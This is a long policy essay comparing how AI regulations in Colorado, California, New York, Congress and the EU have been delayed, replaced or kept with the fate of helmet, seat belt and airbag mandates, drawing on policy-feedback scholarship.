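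Colorado legislators spent two years and three sessions trying to amend the state's AI law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). In August 2025, they could not agree on a rewrite, so they delayed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026. *Colorado Act Legislation*, by the law firm Taft, describes negotiations between people who wanted more consumer protection and people worried about the costs to business. Technology companies warned that the law would drive firms out of the state.

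The negotiations ended soon after the federal government intervened. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to overturn the law, and the Justice Department joined the suit on its side on April 24, 2026. LawFuel, a legal news site, calls this the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law. The department argued that the law's provisions on diversity violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Three days later, a magistrate judge approved a joint request to suspend enforcement. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general also said he would not enforce the law that summer. A replacement bill, SB 26-189, passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on May 14.

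The new law takes effect in January 2027. It drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but still requires companies to disclose their use of AI and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. People who are turned down can get an explanation, correct errors and ask for a human review. The new law also covers more financial and health care organizations than the old one, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The lawsuit probably affected the law's timing more than its content, which both sides had been negotiating since 2024.

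### Washington and the states

Congress could end such laws at once by preempting them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Republican leaders had backed the idea until the night before. A compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years then collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew her support, fearing it would block laws that protect children and musicians. By the time of the vote the moratorium was bound to fail, so senators had little reason to support it.

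Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress did not adopt it, and on December 11 President Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so the order relied on pressure. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) lists the main provisions.

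- The Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States with such laws would lose access to the remaining money in a federal broadband program.

The last provision, which withholds broadband money, resembles the highway penalty that once pushed states to pass helmet laws, but it discourages states from regulating. It is also legally weaker because Congress wrote the highway penalty into a statute, whereas the order withholds the money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States*.

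Most states seem undeterred by the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after it was issued, and Illinois passed its law the following year. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that states were regulating AI more six months after the order than before it. Legislators had given up on broad bills that governors vetoed or derailed, and were passing narrower ones on children's chatbots, hiring and catastrophic risk. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, reports that state regulation is expanding, with support in both parties. Its members have an interest in making the patchwork of state laws look large, but Levy also found that regulation was growing. The exception is Colorado, whose law no longer exists. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* notes that it was the only state law the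 order named.

The federal debate changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. White House officials who had dismissed AI's security risks began to take them seriously, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined safety rules for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock considered it the best federal framework so far but thought the ban on state laws made it harmful on balance. Groups representing industry, labor and civil society opposed the draft, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing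 the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. Like California's SB 53, it defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage. This version would still displace some state rules. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

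By December, there were three main proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Control before release | Status |
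|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Revision released in November |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations | Developers need approval for each advanced model | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards | Discussion draft |

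The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Regulators could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require human oversight of the work, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. The bill is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, Maloy praises the bill for leaving room for Utah's own safeguards. Trahan was still talking with Obernolte, but he had not signed on to the version without preemption. Dropping preemption removed an objection from safety groups but may have lost Trahan a Republican partner.

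None of the three will become law unless Congress acts in the few weeks before its current term ends in January, when Democrats take control. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard has become more likely.

Meanwhile the administration has been restricting AI without a new statute. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that officials were regularly blocking the release of frontier models without specifying their criteria (ARI 2026). By December the White House had also given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. This demand revives the mandatory audits that helped defeat SB 1047. An administration can drop such a demand as easily as it made it. The Supreme Court reviewed the repeal of the airbag rule, but without a published rule there may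 be nothing for a court to review.

### The European Union's Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit, education and policing, and to AI that is a safety component in products such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems used in areas such as hiring and policing, and in August 2027 for safety components in products.

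The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the two dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first change gave employers' screening software 16 more months. The law also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude ones. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, about four months after the law took effect, according to a European Commission announcement that month.

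The delay happened partly because the technical standards that would have told companies how to comply were late, and several governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. But in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission had become worried that regulation was holding back European industry. An official who wanted to help those companies could point to the missing standards, so it is hard to tell whether the practical problems or the concerns about industry mattered more.

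The ban on nudification apps needed no technical standards, since an app made to undress people in images cannot be made compliant. The harm from such images had also just become very visible. Around New Year 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualized images of women and children and posted them on X, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. Few legitimate companies would lobby for nudification apps, whereas thousands of businesses use software to sort job applications. Adding the ban may also have made the package easier to support for members of the European Parliament who disliked the delay.

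### Promises with no law behind them

Companies have also adopted their own restrictions. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped this unilateral commitment, arguing that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on. It promised instead to publish regular reports on risks and plans for reducing them. A year earlier, Google had removed a seven-year-old pledge not to build AI for weapons.

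Anthropic could change its 2023 commitment to pause without a vote in any legislature, and no court could require it to give reasons. Its argument has some force, because a company that pauses alone bears the whole burden while its rivals share the benefit. But that was equally true in 2023, so keeping the commitment had presumably become a greater sacrifice. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

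SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy, but it did not prevent the change. The law lets developers decide what their safety frameworks contain. They may also rewrite a framework, as long as they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This makes it easier to see when a company breaks a commitment, but the company can still withdraw the commitment.

Carmakers largely kept their voluntary promise to make emergency braking standard, but the equipment was cheap and buyers could use it. A pause in AI development would cost a company much more and give its customers no benefit they would notice.

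### Before and after a rule takes effect

Colorado, New York and the European Union all softened or delayed their rules before they applied. The length of the wait may have mattered.

| Rule | Wait from enactment to start, as first set | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | 24 months | Postponed six days before the start |
| Colorado AI Act | 20 months | Delayed, then replaced before the start |
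| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | None for criminal penalties, 12 months for platforms | In force |
| EU nudification ban | 4 months | In force |
| California SB 53 | 3 months | In force |

A long wait before a rule takes effect lets companies calculate what it will cost them before anyone benefits from it. It also gives them time to lobby, sue or find a more sympathetic governor. But legislators give complicated rules more time because they are harder to follow, so complexity may cause both the wait and the retreat. Five cases are too few to separate the two explanations. Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after enactment, close to the wait Colorado set, although the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once.

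Some rules have also failed after taking effect. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to commission and publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but few seem to comply. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The compliance rate is unknown because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

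Buyers may also be evading limits on exports of AI chips. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that reached China through the company Megaspeed. Huang denied having known about it.

### Whether known victims help

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Only two House members voted against it. In December 2025 it was the only entry in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) that had become law. Teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for it, and it imposed few requirements on AI developers. Even in his order against state AI laws, Trump told his advisers to leave states' child safety protections out of any preemption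 proposal.

Support from bereaved parents has not always been enough to get chatbot rules passed. In October 2025 Newsom signed a California law requiring companion chatbots to follow safety procedures when users talk of suicide. The same day he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children away from chatbots that could foreseeably harm them, saying that it might amount to a total ban for minors. Bereaved parents had supported both kinds of protection. In Congress, broader bills on children's online safety have stalled partly over preemption and enforcement, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Senators Schiff and John Curtis introduced another bipartisan bill on children and chatbots in June 2026, described in Office of Sen. John Curtis' *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*.

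The harm that Colorado's law addressed also had victims, but few of them would have known it. Someone whose application an algorithm rejects usually sees only the refusal and can't tell whether the software was biased, whereas a girl whose classmates pass around a fake picture of her knows what happened and often who did it. Colorado's new law requires explanations, which legislators meant as a lighter substitute for the old duties, but these could gradually make people aware that they have a grievance.

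SB 53 took effect on time, even though the disasters it covers have not happened and so have no victims. Its duties are light enough that the companies had little reason to keep fighting it.

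## What made mandates last, and whether AI rules share it

A rule that takes effect intact, as California's SB 53 did, can still be undone once people have to live with it. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics," and later scholars have tried to work out when that new politics protects a policy and when it destroys it.

Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) describes two main channels for policy feedback. A policy gives people resources and incentives, and it gives them information and cues about what it means. Social Security, for example, gave older Americans an income worth defending, and they became the most politically active age group. Partial helmet laws may work through cues. When a legislature requires helmets only for riders under 21, adults may conclude that helmets are for beginners.

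In later work, Pierson explained why some policies become hard to reverse. People pay to set them up, learn to work with them, coordinate with others who do the same, and make plans that assume they will continue. Carmakers did all of this with airbags. Their investment also made seat belt reminders cheaper to add later. Manufacturers told the Transportation Research Board that the sensors advanced airbags use to detect a front-seat occupant can also trigger a reminder. Helmet laws required no comparable investment, and riders could stop wearing helmets as soon as a law was repealed.

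Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complain that policy analysts usually ask only whether a proposal can pass. They want analysts to ask as well whether its effects will be self-reinforcing, building support over time, or self-undermining. Jacobs and Weaver (2014), in *When Policies Undo Themselves*, identify three ways in which policies undermine themselves:

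- Organized groups suffer losses they did not expect.
- Politicians appeal to voters who dislike losing what they have.
- New alternatives to the policy appear.

Helmet laws suffered from the last of these when riders offered to buy medical insurance instead of wearing a helmet. The problem with the interlock was mostly that voters lost something, the ability to start their cars just by turning the key.

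### Why reforms unravel or provoke a backlash

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed six American reforms after they became law, including airline deregulation, a tax overhaul and a program for trading pollution permits. Patashnik argues that lasting reforms destroy the network of agencies, legislators and interest groups that ran the old policy. When Congress deregulated the airlines, it also scheduled the end of the Civil Aeronautics Board, so airlines that wanted their protection back had no agency to ask. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 replaced special tax breaks with lower rates but did not change how Congress wrote tax bills. By 2005 the tax code had undergone more than 15,000 changes, many of which weakened the reform, according to *Reinventing Reform*, Kamarck's review of the book.

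Helmet laws also left the riders' clubs that opposed them intact, and legislatures still met every year or two. But the book covers a particular kind of reform, which *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes as one made for the general public without powerful groups behind it. Most proposals for testing AI models fit that description. The airbag requirement had insurers behind it, so the book's theory is a weaker guide to that case.

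*The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer 2013) looks at laws that never acquired defenders. Some spread their benefits too thinly for anyone to care about keeping the law, and others started paying out too late. Congress began collecting the Social Security payroll tax in 1937 but did not plan to pay pensions until 1942. By 1939 the program was losing popularity to a rival that already paid benefits, and Congress moved the first payments up to 1940. The benefits of Colorado's AI Act also came too late, since companies could see its costs for two years before anyone gained from it.

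Narrow victories are also risky. Research that Patashnik and Zelizer cite found that Congress is more likely to amend a law later if many members voted against it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which only two House members opposed, looks safe by this test. But the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 also passed easily, and Congress repealed it about a year later. It expanded medical benefits for older people and charged the richest of them up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum, and support collapsed even among poorer people who stood to gain. The rumor that officials will be able to switch off cars remotely could do similar damage to the impaired-driver rule.

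Berry, Burden and Howell, whom Patashnik and Zelizer also cite, estimate that a federal spending program has about a 1 percent chance of being terminated in each of its first ten years, or roughly 10 percent over the decade. Helmet laws fell much faster, with 19 states repealing or weakening theirs within 18 months of the penalty's end. Unlike a spending program, a helmet law has no recipients who would lose money if it ended.

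*Countermobilization* (Patashnik, 2023) examines policies that provoke organized resistance by imposing losses, overreaching or challenging arrangements to which people are attached. In a review of the book, SoRelle (2025) explains that opponents need a motive, the means to organize and an opportunity. Riders' dislike of helmets gave them a motive, their clubs gave them the means, and every legislative session gave them an opportunity. Drivers in 1974 had a strong motive and needed little organization because Congress was ready to listen. ChatGPT users who wanted to keep GPT-4o also had a motive, but they had no law to attack.

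SoRelle thinks Patashnik's definition of backlash covers too much ordinary politics and suggests reserving the word for groups that fear losing status. Many riders see riding as part of who they are, so their campaign would qualify, but the drivers' complaints probably would not. This difference may help explain why the drivers stopped writing once the interlock was gone, while ABATE still lobbies in state capitols decades after most states gave it what it wanted.

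Backlash may also have become more common. Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, classified 1,932 New York Times articles from 1960 to 2019 that mentioned a backlash over a domestic issue. The five years with the most articles included 2016, 2017 and 2019, though journalists may simply have started using the word more often. But Patashnik also argues that close elections and divided parties encourage people who lose a policy fight to keep fighting, which would make AI rules harder to settle than the road rules of the 1980s.

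### The four road rules compared

| | Helmet laws | Seat belt interlock | Seat belt use laws | Airbag requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act, and how often | The rider, on every trip | The driver, at every start | Drivers and passengers, on every trip | The manufacturer, once per car |
| Who profits from the rule | States, while highway money depended on it; insurers a little | Nobody | Carmakers until 1989; insurers | Insurers, then carmakers selling safety |
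| Does compliance become a habit? | For some riders | No; many owners disconnected it | For most people | No action needed |
| Who else is at risk without it | Few people directly, though the public pays some bills | Mainly other occupants | Mainly other occupants | Passengers who did not choose the car |
| Does it rest on a removable outside lever? | Yes, until 1976 and again until 1995 | No | Partly, through the 1984 bargain and a later penalty | No |
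| Can anyone count the deaths? | Yes, every year | Barely, after one model year | Yes | Yes, including those that airbags caused |
| Result | Most states repealed or narrowed them | Congress banned the requirement | Adults covered in 49 states | Still in force |

The table is weak evidence by itself. Six yes-or-no features allow 64 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them, so several explanations fit equally well. The cases also influenced one another. NHTSA required the interlock because passive restraints were late, and states passed belt laws partly because carmakers wanted to avoid airbags.

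The four rules are also well known because of how they ended, and choosing cases by their outcome makes a pattern look stronger than it may be.

 

Patashnik and Zelizer repeat the political scientist Andrea Campbell's complaint that research on policy feedback also focuses on cases where feedback appeared and neglects those where it did not. *Countermobilization* partly avoids this problem by including changes that provoked little resistance, such as the savings and loan bailout. A fairer test of the road rules would add a random sample of NHTSA's less controversial standards, such as the one for brake hoses.

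All four cases are also American. Weston traces similar debates about liberty and social cost in Britain, which made both helmets and seat belts compulsory and still requires them. British riders had one parliament to persuade, while American riders had 50 legislatures and could try a new one each year.

Even within the United States, the table does not show why Virginia kept its helmet law and Pennsylvania did not. Riders in both states had to put on a helmet for every trip, and both legislatures had faced the same federal penalty.

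### The same features in AI rules

Whether a mandate requires people to act separates airbags from helmets and the interlock, but belt laws have lasted even though they require action on every trip. How much a rule bothers people probably matters more than how often they must obey it.

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are like the airbag requirement in that they put duties on a few developers, and people using chatbots don't notice them. A limit on what adults may do with a chatbot would be closer to a helmet law, because users would encounter it in every conversation.

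An AI rule that protects only minors resembles a partial helmet law, which covers only young riders. Legislatures found those laws easy to keep because they left adult voters alone. But the AI rule would be just as hard to enforce, because a chatbot company cannot be sure of a user's age without checking everyone's. Adults would then have to pass a check before using the product, much as they would with an interlock.

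Filters that block dangerous requests would create a similar problem. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches all of these but also stops 0.1 percent of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would stop 100 dangerous ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about ten of every eleven blocked users would have a fair complaint.

Businesses that stood to profit supported some mandates. Insurers saved the airbag rule in court, and carmakers funded the spread of seat belt laws. But profit does not explain why belt laws outlasted the carmakers' interest in them, or why insurers and hospitals could not save helmet laws in Florida and Michigan.

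Patashnik and Zelizer observe that laws whose benefits are spread thinly sometimes survive because they give service providers an income to protect. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would have independent organizations test AI models, and those organizations would have a reason to defend the law every year. They might also become lenient if the developers whose models they test choose and pay them.

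**Habit.** Habit protected belt laws far better than it protected helmet laws.

AI companies may well get used to testing models and publishing reports, especially once they employ people to do it. Users, meanwhile, are getting used to companion chatbots without limits, and each year of this gives them more to lose from a later restriction, as the protests over GPT-4o suggest. Rules on users would therefore probably meet less resistance if they came early.

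The end of the federal penalty explains the timing of the helmet repeals better than anything else. But most of the surviving universal helmet laws date from when the penalty was in force, so a law passed under outside pressure can gain other support.

President Biden's order on reporting safety tests lasted less than 15 months because it depended on who was president. The White House's current demand for outside audits has the same weakness. State AI laws depend on state legislatures, and most have survived federal pressure, though Congress could still preempt them.

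The remaining two features, harm to others and the counting of deaths, are where the road cases and AI differ most.

### Where AI differs from cars

A motorcyclist who rides without a helmet mostly endangers himself. *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* describes John Stuart Mill's view that someone's liberty may be restricted to prevent harm to others, but not for the person's own good. Many AI harms fall on people who never used the system, such as a girl whose classmates make fake nude pictures of her. Mill's principle therefore supports many AI restrictions, though it never supported helmet laws, and this should make the AI restrictions easier to keep.

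The advantage is smaller when victims do not know they were harmed, such as job applicants rejected by a biased program. It disappears for rules that protect adults from the chatbots they use. Defenders of those rules would have to argue for paternalism, which defenders of helmet laws were reluctant to do.

AI rules are also harder to keep than helmet laws because their opponents are richer, and hobbyists who publish open models give the industry sympathetic allies. Carmakers were rich too, and they lost, but their resistance delayed airbags for about two decades, and the other side included State Farm, an insurer that could afford to take the government to the Supreme Court. AI has no equivalent yet of the insurers who pay for car injuries. The SAFE AI Act's liability provisions might create one, if developers bought insurance against claims and their insurers began to demand safer models.

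The worst harms that AI laws aim to prevent may not produce an annual death toll. Without one, defenders of a law cannot point to a trend, and a legislator who votes for repeal may never have to answer for the consequences. This also makes AI rules harder to keep, though perhaps less than it seems, because motorcycle deaths are among the best-counted deaths in the country and states still repealed helmet laws.

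Aviation shows that rules against rare disasters can earn public credit. Kamarck helped set up a federal commission on air safety after a 1996 crash, and the industry and its regulator resisted many of its proposals. Ten years later, a New York Times article on improved airline safety credited the commission's work. This account is Kamarck's own, and airlines have long kept records of accidents. The incident reports that California and New York require could eventually provide such a record for AI.

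AI systems also change faster than legislatures update laws, so a law can lose its effect without anyone repealing it. Political scientists call this drift. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every year, then two years after a company spends $400 million on a model, a competitor could match it for $100 million and fall outside the law.

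Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that people adopt AI much more slowly than laboratories improve it, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. This is partly reassuring, because a hospital has to test and approve a system before relying on it, which gives regulators time. Criminals do not wait for approval, however, so the argument applies better to rules on hospitals and employers than to rules on hacking tools. Drift is a reason to expect AI rules to be harder to keep effective, even if they remain law.

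International competition is harder to assess. A carmaker could not escape the airbag rule by building cars abroad, because the rule applied to every new car sold in the United States. Similarly, an AI law that covers every model offered to a country's residents gives foreign companies no advantage there. But a law on how companies train models binds only the companies under its jurisdiction, and their rivals elsewhere can continue as before. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for dropping its promise to pause. Competition therefore threatens rules on development more than rules on sale, though the European Union's delay suggests that it can threaten rules on use too.

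### Designing a rule to last

The airbag case gives good support for putting the duty on producers, but the interlock mandate, which did not last, was legally a duty on producers too. A producer rule is more likely to last if customers barely notice it, as with a testing or reporting requirement. If it makes the product worse in ordinary use, customers may come to oppose the rule.

A bargain can give an industry a reason to support a rule. Elizabeth Dole's 1984 offer led carmakers to lobby for belt laws, and most of the laws remained after the offer expired. Kamarck quotes Patashnik's view that "side payments are often needed" to pass laws in the general interest, but she also blames the failure of a 2008 climate bill on too many of them.

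The obvious concession to offer in AI policy is preemption of state laws. The draft Great American AI Act included it and drew objections from several sides. Preemption is a major concession because it removes the state laws that would remain if Congress later weakened the federal one. Dole's bargain did the opposite, leaving states with laws that did not depend on Washington.

A closer copy would set a strict requirement, such as government approval before release, and waive it for developers that met a lighter one, such as passing outside tests. It would work only if companies believed the government would otherwise enforce the strict requirement. Carmakers had reason to believe this in 1984 because the Supreme Court had just ruled against the repeal.

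Legislators should distinguish phasing a rule in from delaying it. Dole's rule applied to a growing share of new cars each year, so by the final deadline carmakers had already spent much of the money. The EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's act each had one distant start date, so until then companies had more to gain from lobbying for a postponement than from preparing. An AI law could require incident reporting at once and add audits in stages, beginning with a company's most capable model. NHTSA's emergency braking standard carries the same risk as the EU and Colorado laws, because it sets one main deadline five years after the rule, and the agency has already proposed moving it.

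Speed assistance and stability control suggest that people accept a device more readily when they can override it. Similarly, Kamarck notes that Congress made the 2003 prescription drug benefit voluntary after the 1988 Medicare act failed. For AI, an override suits warnings meant to protect the user, such as a chatbot's suggestion to take a break. An override would defeat a safeguard against users who intend to hurt someone else, since they would be the most likely to use one.

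The passive restraint rule survived in 1983 because NHTSA had to give adequate reasons for repealing it. That requirement applies only to agencies, so it would not have stopped the legislatures, the president or the company that have weakened AI rules so far. It would matter more if Congress told an agency to write detailed AI standards, since a later administration would then have to justify withdrawing them. The agency could still miss its deadlines, as NHTSA often has.

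A government can also encourage safety without a mandate. Europe's car safety ratings give a higher score to cars with good seat belt reminders, according to the Transportation Research Board, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to fit them and there is no law for opponents to repeal. Published safety ratings for AI systems might similarly influence the businesses that buy them. They would have little effect on a developer whose customers care only about ability or price.

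### The case for rules that are easy to change

A bad rule can last a long time. The eight-second limit on seat belt buzzers survived until 2012, long after NHTSA had evidence that such a short warning did nothing. It probably lasted because few people had heard of it.

Early airbags show the risk of locking in a rule too soon. They killed people partly because NHTSA's crash test required them to inflate with so much force. NHTSA could change the test in 1997 because Congress's 1991 statute required airbags but left the technical standard to the agency. If the statute had specified how forcefully airbags must inflate, carmakers would have had to wait for Congress to change it.

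AI legislators know less about their subject than NHTSA knew about crashes, so they have even more reason to divide a law in this way. Congress could write the duty to test models and report incidents into law and let an agency revise the tests. But an agency can use its discretion to weaken a rule as well as to improve it. NHTSA withdrew the passive restraint rule in 1981 under the same general powers that later let it make airbags safer.

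Revision can also help a policy last. Patashnik and Zelizer credit Congress's 1939 and 1950 changes to Social Security with making the program secure. Both times, Congress wanted the program to succeed, but opponents of AI rules who ask for flexibility may not want those rules to succeed.

A different objection is that AI policy should depend less on rules for developers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defenses and write that resilience "must become central." By resilience they mean society's ability to withstand harm when prevention fails. Airbags work on the same principle, protecting people in crashes that were not prevented. For AI, resilience could mean helping hospitals and water utilities fix software flaws before attackers find them.

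Kapoor and colleagues also warn against protecting existing arrangements for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example. New York's restrictions on robotaxis have lasted, but that does not show they make roads safer.

Resilience is also hard to sustain, because it depends on public spending and Congress tends to spread money across many districts. The Model Cities program of the 1960s was meant to concentrate help on about a dozen struggling cities. Patashnik and Zelizer recount that by the time the law passed, 227 congressional districts were eligible, but the budget had not grown. No city received enough money to make the program worth fighting for, and a few years later it was folded into another fund.
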